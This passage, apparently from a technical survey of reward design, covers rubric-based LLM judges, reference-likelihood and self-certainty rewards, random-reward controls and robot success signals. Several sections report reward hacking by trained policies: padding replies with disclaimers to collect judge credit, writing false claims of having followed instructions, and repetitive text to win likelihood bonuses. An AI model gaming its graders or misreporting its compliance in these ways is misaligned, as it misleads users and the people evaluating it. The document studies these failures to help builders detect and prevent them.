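All five judges were too lenient more often than too strict, which the policy can exploit. The team chose GPT-4o-mini as its weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as its strong one. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice because Gunjal and colleagues used it for their rewards.

The panel can also be wrong. Its members scored between 79 and 81 against about 3,200 marks per field from human experts, on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Since the strong judge agrees with the experts as well as the panel's members do, some of its disagreements with the panel are probably the panel's mistakes.

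### The exploitation rate

As with the planted words, a judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to what the policy will exploit, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and counted those that all three panel members rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

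Suppose the judge has just begun to credit the wedding reply for declining clearly (weight 5), thanking the friend (weight 3) and suggesting another way to celebrate (weight 2). The whole panel accepts the first credit and rejects the second, and two of the three members reject the third. Only credits that the whole panel rejects count as exploitation, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. Counting majority rejections would raise it to 50%, so requiring unanimity gives a cautious figure. The real measurements pool the criteria from 300 test prompts in each field.

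With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In weak-judge medical runs with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

The rate could also rise without any new exploitation, because once the model's answers stop improving, the judge's random errors make up a larger share of new credits. The reward curves suggest this is not the whole explanation. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and random errors alone would not raise it. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of the run, then fell to 0.36.

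HealthBench scores followed the same pattern as the panel's scores. The weak-judge policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper reports this loss as 25% in its text, but its listed scores imply 19%. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with reward models. The strong-judge policy scored 31.6% at step 450, close to its peak.

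### What the judges got wrong

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error covered them, in similar shares:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion asks for thanks and a clear refusal, and the judge credits a reply that only says thank you.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The criterion asks for a warning not to drive, and the judge credits a reply that says only that the tablets cause drowsiness.
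- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion asks for a kidney function test, and the judge credits "routine blood tests".

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more errors of the same types rather than discovering new ones.

Stricter instructions probably won't fix this, since the grading prompt already told judges to reject a criterion unless the reply met every part of it. About a third of all the wrong credits went to replies that did only one of the two things a criterion demanded. Splitting such criteria in two might help, since the judge could then mark each part separately, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

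### Faults the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge would still be applying an incomplete rubric. To look for this problem, the team had the panel of three models compare replies from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the starting model's replies on 500 prompts. The panel chose the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the starting model's on 78.4% when judging without it.

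The panel also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward replies for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which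 a policy can add to almost any medical reply. The average length of replies grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Suppose a rubric gives a response one point for each of nine facts it includes and one point if it contains no false statements. A policy that adds three of the facts and one falsehood gains three points and loses one. Further falsehoods don't lower the score, because the response has already lost the point for accuracy.

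The team compared replies to the same prompt from different stages of training. Replies that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims had almost no relation to the number of criteria met. These replies may therefore contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

These are correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the weights and retrain, which would directly test their explanation. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed, so the results don't show how much another run might differ.

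The judging without a rubric wasn't neutral either. The panel had instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it also describes the fault this training produces, and a more open question might have given a smaller majority. On HealthBench conversations, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. All the judges in these comparisons were models, and human readers might disagree with them about when a thorough reply becomes bloated.

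Even so, replacing the weak training judge with the strong one also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Measuring the exploitation rate requires calling three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can read the rubric.

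At each checkpoint, the builder puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and samples ten replies to each of 300 prompts. The policy then assigns a probability to every token of those replies twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the user's prompt. The gap is

average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training later raises the first average to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2, which means the policy has become more likely to write such replies without the rubric. The builder keeps the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero.

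This works because following a visible rubric is much easier than guessing a hidden one. In medicine, the panel gave the starting model 0.75 when the model could read the criteria, about twice the weak-judge policy's highest score without them. That gives training a good, fairly steady target.

In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so it couldn't be used to tell when the panel's reward had peaked. In the weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of policy, using the gap to decide when to stop gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. This was a small improvement over using the training reward, which gave a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below the best.

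The signal measures progress towards following the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault that the rubric omits. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the end, yet the panel preferred the starting model when it judged without the rubric. Builders still need some comparisons by people or judges who haven't seen the rubric.

### Combining judges

Builders can combine several judges in an ensemble, as they can with reward models. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model scored 25.7% on HealthBench before training, and between 29.6% and 33.9% after training with one of five single judges. Averaging two judges' scores did not improve on the better judge alone. The policy reached 29.6% when trained with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, 33.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 30.7% with their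 average.

The team then added two refinements. The first gives more weight to judges that are more confident. The program reads the probability a judge gives to each rating from 1 to 5, rather than a single rating, then computes the average and variance and weights the judge by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and another is split evenly between 1 and 5. The second has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2, and the combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or about 3.8. A plain average would give 3.5.

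The other refinement drops replies on which the judges disagree too much. If their ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the program replaces the reply's reward with its group's average, so GRPO learns nothing from that reply.

With both refinements, using DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together as judges gave a score of 36.4%, compared with 33.9% for the best single judge. Confidence weighting without the filter gave only 33.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, where no judge grades the answers, the gain from 40.6% to 41.2% was not statistically significant.

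The recipe also looks sensitive to the exact disagreement limit. In a test with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the chosen limit raised the score from 31.4% to 33.0%, but a slightly stricter limit gave 30.1% and a slightly looser one gave 27.3%. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, which may explain why it was the best single judge here despite being the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The ensemble still ranked first when a model from another family did the grading.

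As with reward models, errors that the judges share remain, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, judges with very different accuracy made the same mix of errors. Liu and colleagues point out that discarding disagreements also has a drawback. If one judge notices dangerous advice that the other misses, the filter throws away that reply's reward. A builder could send such cases to a person instead.

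### Letting a program check what it can

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a judge that can write and run short Python programs. It uses them to check criteria about the text itself, such as word limits or forbidden words, and judges the rest by reading. It doesn't look up factual claims, so it would not catch a wrong dose.

One test prompt requires a reply to use the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR counted 16 in one reply and 13 in the other, and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, the jointly trained rubric writer and judge from Xu and colleagues, wrote the same rule but could check it only by reading the text. It chose the reply with 13 every time.

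The policy learned to exploit this weakness during training. After GRPO with Rubric-ARM as the reward, 56 of its 541 replies on IFEval explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one reply from the starting model and at most two from policies trained with ReVeR. The share of prompts on which the policy met every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, whereas ReVeR raised it to 76.0%. But the Rubric-ARM policy's score on Arena-Hard, a general test of chat quality, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, so a builder who watched only that test would have thought the training had succeeded. Adjusting for style reduced the gain from 9.1 points to 2.5.

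Running code may not explain the whole difference, because ReVeR also scores each reply separately and writes its criteria from the prompt alone. Rubric-RM, another judge without tools, led to only one claim of compliance, so a judge that only reads replies doesn't always lead to this hack. The training method also mattered. With DPO, Rubric-ARM raised the policy's score on the same strict measure to 73.9%. Unlike DPO, GRPO kept sampling new replies, so it could keep reinforcing whatever the judge rewarded.

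*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds fixed rules to rubrics for questions about images. Suppose a criterion requires the reply to give the time on a clock. One model extracts the time from the reply, and a fixed rule compares it with the correct time. This model isn't given the picture or the correct time, so it can't fill in an answer missing from the reply. A judge handles criteria that no rule can check. A reply that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward.

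To test the scoring, the team built 250 bad replies of each of several kinds and measured how often they received undeserved credit.

| Scoring method | No final answer | Written to fool the scorer | Accuracy on ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Without the fixed rule | 15.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |
| With the image and correct answer visible | 15.7% | 22.4% | 94.6% |

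The differences are modest for samples of this size, and 18% is still a lot of undeserved credit. The three methods look equally good on ordinary replies (last column), so only deliberately bad replies show which is easiest to exploit.

Policies trained with the full method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 tests than policies trained with a verifier that checked only the final answer. Yu and colleagues used those same tests to pick each method's best checkpoint, so both methods' averages are probably somewhat too high.

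### Penalties for unwanted content

Since the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes, the obvious fix is to add criteria that penalise faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step but did not try it. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the penalties from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score, which suggests that a few model-written penalties have little effect.

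The weight of the accuracy criterion may be part of the reason. In the example with nine facts, it would have to be worth more than three points for adding three facts and a falsehood to lower the score. A penalty for each false statement would also make falsehoods after the first lower the score. But to apply either penalty, the judge has to identify which statements are false, whereas it can credit a listed fact just by finding it in the reply. Heavier penalties could therefore replace an omission in the rubric with more errors by the judge, and no rubric can list every way a reply might mislead.

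A fault is easier to penalize once someone has seen it. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which Mahmoud and colleagues cite, reports that policies wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and proposes criteria against this. The compliance claims on IFEval would be another good target for such criteria.

Reply length can be measured without a judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised the share of replies that reached the test's limit of about 4,000 characters from 4% to 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty cut the average reply from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the HealthBench score from 29.6% to 31.4%. Part of that rise may come from avoiding the cutoff, which 43% of replies had reached without the penalty.

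### Small trained judges

Better checking usually costs more, but Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an effective judge cheaply. They left a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to estimate the probability that a reply meets a criterion, instead of having the model write a verdict. GPT-4o supplied the 3,766 training labels for about $2.43.

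With this judge, a policy's score on science rubrics rose from 0.232 to 0.643, and judging took 2.3 hours. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts, the score rose to 0.594 and judging took 25 hours. GPT-4o provided both the training labels and the final scores, so its errors could inflate the result. In a blind comparison, however, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's replies to the starting model's on 72 of 100 questions.

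This is compatible with the panel's preference for the starting model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, because that model was already a finished chatbot, while Xie and colleagues started from a base model that could improve far more by learning to answer fully.

The most accurate small judge did not train the best policy. An 8-billion-parameter version of the classifier agreed with GPT-4o's labels more closely than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, but its policy scored only 0.506. Liu and Wang also found that Rubric-ARM predicted preferences better than Rubric-RM but trained a worse policy with GRPO. Xie and colleagues suggest that their larger classifiers gave too many replies scores near the limit, so GRPO had little difference between scores to learn from. To check for this before a long run, a builder can score several replies to each of a few hundred prompts and count the prompts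 whose replies all get nearly the same score.

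## Rewards drawn from reference answers or the model's own confidence

Any judge is an extra model to run during training, and the policy can learn to exploit it. Some methods score text without a judge or human labellers, drawing the reward from a known good answer or from how much the policy's own answers agree and how certain it is of them. A third approach trains on tasks that a program can check, in the hope that the improvement carries over to tasks that it can't.

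### The probability of a reference answer

Many questions come with a reference answer but no program that can recognise the same answer in other words. Gunjal and colleagues turned such answers into rubrics. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use them directly. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes only its reasoning. A program then appends the reference answer and reads off the probability that the policy gives to it:

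reward = π(reference answer | question, reasoning).

For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the tokens' probabilities.

Suppose the question is how many apples are left, the answer is 6, and the policy writes four pieces of reasoning. The reward for each piece is the probability that the policy would write "6" after it. Here the rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. VeriFree subtracts from each the average of the other three, so the advantages are +0.67, +0.27, −0.40 and −0.53. With a verifier, the policy would have sampled one answer after each piece of reasoning, and the second piece would have scored 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives it 0.6 every time, which is the same on average but removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

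The update also makes the reference answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. Reasoning that ends in "a total of 7 apples" gets almost no reward, so the update barely trains the policy to write "6" after a wrong sum.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas, VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate verifier model gave 47.0%. The join between reasoning and answer needs checking in any reimplementation, because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what follows. Zhou and colleagues end the reasoning partway through the tag that opens the answer, where the split is always the same.

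### Why the signal weakens for an essay

VeriFree is equivalent to a verifier only if the answer can be written correctly in just one way. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and the policy, after perfect reasoning, writes "1.6" 70% of the time. Its reward is then at most 0.3, even though it is always right. Zhou and colleagues found that one reference answer still gave enough signal for questions like theirs.

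A wedding reply has far more acceptable versions. Suppose the reference reply suggests a dinner after the honeymoon. Reasoning that leads to an equally kind offer to help with the flowers makes the reference reply less likely, so it gets a lower reward. If 1,000 replies were equally good and the policy wrote each of them equally often, its reward would be 0.001. For an essay, the reward mostly measures how closely the output resembles the reference essay.

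Length adds a numerical problem. If the policy gives every token of a 200-token reference a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, and differences between numbers that small provide almost no signal. There are several ways to rescale them:

- *Average the token probabilities.* *RLPR* (2025) does this because multiplying them punishes synonyms too heavily. If four tokens have a probability of 0.9 and a fifth, where the policy prefers a synonym, has 0.01, the product is 0.007 and the average is 0.72. Even the fifth root of the product, which corrects for length, is only 0.37.
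- *Rank the attempts.* NOVER, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, computes the reference's perplexity after each attempt and rewards attempts by their rank within the group. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and lower is better.
- *Take the logarithm.* The 200-token reply then scores −21.1, and raising every token's probability to 0.91 improves the score to −18.9, a difference large enough to train on.

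*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. On maths questions with short answers, all the rewards did about as well as a verifier. When it always chose its most probable token, the Qwen model solved 56.8% of problems after training on log-probability, 56.5% after training on plain probability and 55.9% after training with a verifier.

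On long mathematical proofs, however, the Qwen model learned nothing when the reward was plain probability, and the perplexity of the reference proofs stayed at 3.27. Using log-probability lowered it to 2.77, as did ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the proofs. Meanwhile, the model's reasoning shrank from 226 tokens to 5, which covered only the formatting, so the model had stopped reasoning and was learning to imitate the proofs.

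One likely cause is that, before training, attempts with shorter reasoning tended to predict the reference better. Penalizing short reasoning kept it from shrinking but made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that in an earlier study, reinforcement learning eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, with roughly ten times as much training. They measured only how well the policies predicted the reference proofs, so the results don't show which policies wrote better proofs.

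Newer methods try to give credit to answers worded differently from the reference. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) have the policy write its own answer, then measure how probable the reference becomes given that answer. An answer of "1.6" makes "8/5" likely, so it earns partial credit. This should help with equivalent expressions, but a good essay need not make a different good essay more probable. Fine-tuning is therefore a better first step for a builder with long reference texts, since it is simpler and did equally well.

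### Majority votes and self-certainty

If there is no reference answer, the policy's own samples can supply a provisional one. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), the policy answers each unlabelled test question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the samples and rewards those that match the label.

Suppose the policy answers a question ten times and writes "12" six times and "15" four times. Each "12" gets a reward of 1 and each "15" a reward of 0, so GRPO gives them advantages of +0.82 and −1.22 respectively. These values don't depend on which answer is correct.

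In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with labels fixed beforehand by majority vote. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 27.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels. But when they tried TTRL itself on other model families, it often brought no gain.

Voting works only when a program can check whether two answers match. Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), removes this requirement by rewarding self-certainty. For each token, it uses a KL divergence to measure how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, then averages the results over the reply. With only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores 0.51. GRPO uses the reply's average score in place of an external reward.

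Self-certainty can score any text, including the wedding reply. But a policy may be most certain when it writes a stock phrase, so the reward could favour a bland refusal over a thoughtful one.

### Collapse into confident error

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested voting and certainty rewards over long runs. Every method helped at first and later made the model worse. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the starting model rather than on engineering choices.

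Their explanation is that all these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 40% and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. With β = 0.2, its weight is 0.4 × exp(5), or about 59, against 0.6 for everything else, so the best policy writes it 99% of the time. Accuracy rises from 40% to 99% if that answer is right, but if the right answer was a close second at 35%, its probability falls to about 0.6%.

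Methods that repeat the vote during training can reinforce an early mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote with each round and proposes checking answers with an outside tool.

Rewarding likelihood directly can also make the writing worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a training run in which replies that passed a verifier received a bonus for being probable under the reference model. Average length rose from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality scores fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The replies had become highly repetitive, since repeated text is easy to predict.

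Two statistics can track a voting run without labels. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the match rate as the leading answer's share of the samples, and the flip rate as how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. If 58 of 64 samples agree and the leading answer hasn't changed for 20 steps, the match rate is 0.91 and the flip rate is zero. The policy has settled on an answer, but possibly a wrong one, so the builder still needs correct labels for a sample of questions.

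Stopping early is also safer than planning to repair a collapsed policy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports a majority-vote experiment on 64 questions in which a collapsed policy needed a higher exploration setting to escape collapse than the setting at which a healthy policy collapsed.

He and colleagues found that majority voting is safest on small, specialised question sets. Training on these sets avoided collapse even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. Voting is therefore reasonable for adapting a model to a narrow set of questions with short answers, but poorly suited to a long, general training run.

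### Random rewards and the controls they call for

An increase in test scores doesn't prove that the reward contained useful information. Shao and colleagues used five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
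| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The same model family gained much less on new questions. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the wrong-answer and coin-toss rewards, and some got worse.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% with no training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

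A coin-toss reward favours no behaviour on average, so something else must have strengthened the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one round. If the limit were 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.02 could rise only to 0.024 before the limit applied. A token at 0.85 could rise to 1 without reaching its upper limit of 1.02, but a fall would still stop at 0.68. Random pushes up and down therefore tend to make common tokens more common. When the team removed the limit, the reliable gain disappeared, and scores in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

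Other researchers dispute this account. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. They also report a study in which the limit had too small an effect to matter and models outside the Qwen family improved. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards, but suggests that a mismatched prompt format had made the starting score too low. These explanations could all be partly right.

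The main lesson for builders is to include a training run with random rewards. If a new reward adds 25 points and random rewards add 21, only about 4 points are evidence that the new reward helps. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this control, along with tests on several model families. The test questions should also be newer than the model's training data. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt and a few worked examples, which require no training. Random rewards should be tested in several runs because their effects vary with the seed.

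### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

A builder could also train a chatbot on maths, using a dependable verifier, and hope that its advice improves too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluated more than 20 reasoning models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other kinds of task, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities. However, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that both methods can lower performance outside reasoning tasks, though reinforcement learning usually does less damage.

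In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the reward. Language models judged the two chat tests.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
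| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat with reward model, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Maths with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Maths training also improved chat performance, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Some of that gain may reflect a base model learning to answer requests at all. A model trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 61.2. More checkable data didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored 30.3.

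Transfer from chat to maths was stronger than the reverse. Chat training used no reference answers, yet it improved MATH-500 scores almost as much as maths training did. This result needs to be checked against the random-reward control because the model comes from the Qwen family, although the team reports the same pattern in a Llama model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, chat-only training lowered maths accuracy, so the starting model probably matters.

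Adding maths after chat training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2 but left the Arena-Hard score about the same, so whether there appears to be a loss depends on the benchmark. Scores also depend on the judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the maths-trained one on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13.

Neither chat test directly measures whether the model stops admitting ignorance, a risk that matters for advice. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists fewer refusals to answer, poorer calibration and weaker instruction-following among the side effects of this training. A simple verifier gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the model's expected reward. It is unsettled whether the whole process makes models invent more facts. The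 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning made models invent fewer facts, and another in which reinforcement learning often made them invent more, even after fine-tuning.

A builder who wants a model to give good advice should therefore include open-ended prompts in training, with a reward suited to them, and use maths as a supplement. The final tests should include questions that have no answer, such as the dose of a medicine that doesn't exist, to check whether the model's replies still point out that there is no answer.

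## Hand-written rewards for robots

A robot's training program can't directly measure whether a shirt is folded. Before writing a reward for folding, someone needs a way to give the program data on what happened to the shirt.

### Finding out whether the robot succeeded

A simulator stores every object's position, so checking that a cup is on a shelf takes a line of code. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, and gave the policy the exact position and orientation of both bricks. They note that a real robot might need extra instruments to locate the bricks.

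On a real robot, a program usually has to estimate the cup's position from camera images, with some error. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a policy in simulation to pick up a box, then ran it on a real arm with a neural network estimating the box's position from images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in the positions, it succeeded in all five.

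If the program needs only a success label, a builder has several options.

| Source of the label | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| A person presses a key | Someone's attention during every attempt | Slips, and standards that vary between people or over a long day |
| An added sensor, such as a scale under the shelf | Installation for each task, then almost nothing per attempt | Anything the sensor doesn't measure, such as a bowl that weighs as much as the cup |
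| A scripted check on measured positions | Programming time, plus a source of positions | Near misses inside the tolerance, and gaps in the rule |

The tolerance in a scripted check has to suit the task. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) gives a reward of 0 when the object is within 5 cm of its target and −1 otherwise. That tolerance is reasonable for pushing a block across a table, but a sleeve 5 cm out of place would spoil a folded shirt.

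For the shirt, a person is the natural choice to judge success at first, since someone has to crumple it again after each attempt anyway. *SLOPE* (2026), a robot-learning method, also relies on an operator to confirm each success on a real robot. The main alternative the paper mentions is a classifier trained to recognise success in camera images.

### Why rewarding only success teaches so little

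The simplest reward is a sparse one, 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Suppose that folding a shirt has three stages (picking it up, flattening it and folding it) and that an untrained policy gets through each one 20% of the time. It completes all three in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of its attempts, or one in 125. At three minutes each, 125 attempts take more than six hours, and there is a 37% chance that none of them succeeds. An attempt that flattens the shirt perfectly but fails to fold it scores 0, the same as one that never touches it.

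Rare successes also make labelling errors more harmful. If 1% of failures are mislabelled as successes, 125 attempts will produce on average one real success and 1.24 false ones, so more than half of the reward goes to failures. Once the policy gets through each stage 60% of the time, it succeeds in more than one attempt in five, so the same error rate does much less harm.

Popov and colleagues saw this difficulty in their simulation. With a sparse reward, the arm learned to grasp a brick and to stack one already in its gripper, but it made no progress on the whole task.

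### Making success less rare

One remedy is to start some attempts partway through the task. The policy in the example succeeds one time in five if the shirt is already flat. Popov and colleagues first tried starting some attempts with the brick in the gripper, but the arm still didn't learn the whole task from the sparse reward. When they instead started attempts at random points along an earlier policy's successful runs, the arm learned to stack from the sparse reward in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. On a real robot, a person could bring each attempt to its starting point by remote control.

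Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced, lets a policy learn from failed attempts. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, such as "move the box to point A". Suppose the box ends up at point B. The program stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and a reward of −1 for every step, and once with B as the goal and a reward of 0 for the last step. The same actions would have moved the box to B whatever the goal was, so the second record is a valid example of how to reach B. As the policy learns to reach more places, it gets better at reaching A.

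The team illustrated this with a row of switches. The policy flips one switch at a time to match a target pattern and gets no reward until every switch is right. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 switches, and relabelling extended this to 50. On three simulated tasks with a robot arm, the algorithm they used nearly mastered all three with relabelling but solved none without it. The most useful substitute goals were positions that the box reached later in the same attempt.

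Relabelling requires a program that can identify which goal an attempt achieved. This is easy for a box, where the goal is a position, but a shirt has no such short description, and storing a crumpled heap as the goal mostly teaches the robot to make heaps. The robot also learns only from outcomes that occur, so when training it to lift a box to a point in the air, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of the attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

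Demonstrations give the policy examples of success from the start. The method in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* outperformed relabelling on the same three kinds of task, including one that relabelling alone never solved.

### Demonstrations and corrections on real robots

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines a sparse reward with human help on real robots.

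1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. The team trains a classifier on them to supply the reward, and adds more images if it makes mistakes.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.
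4. Each update draws half of its data from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from the practice attempts.

The operator corrects the robot often at first and less as it improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the value function, which predicts future reward, too optimistic and can destabilize training.

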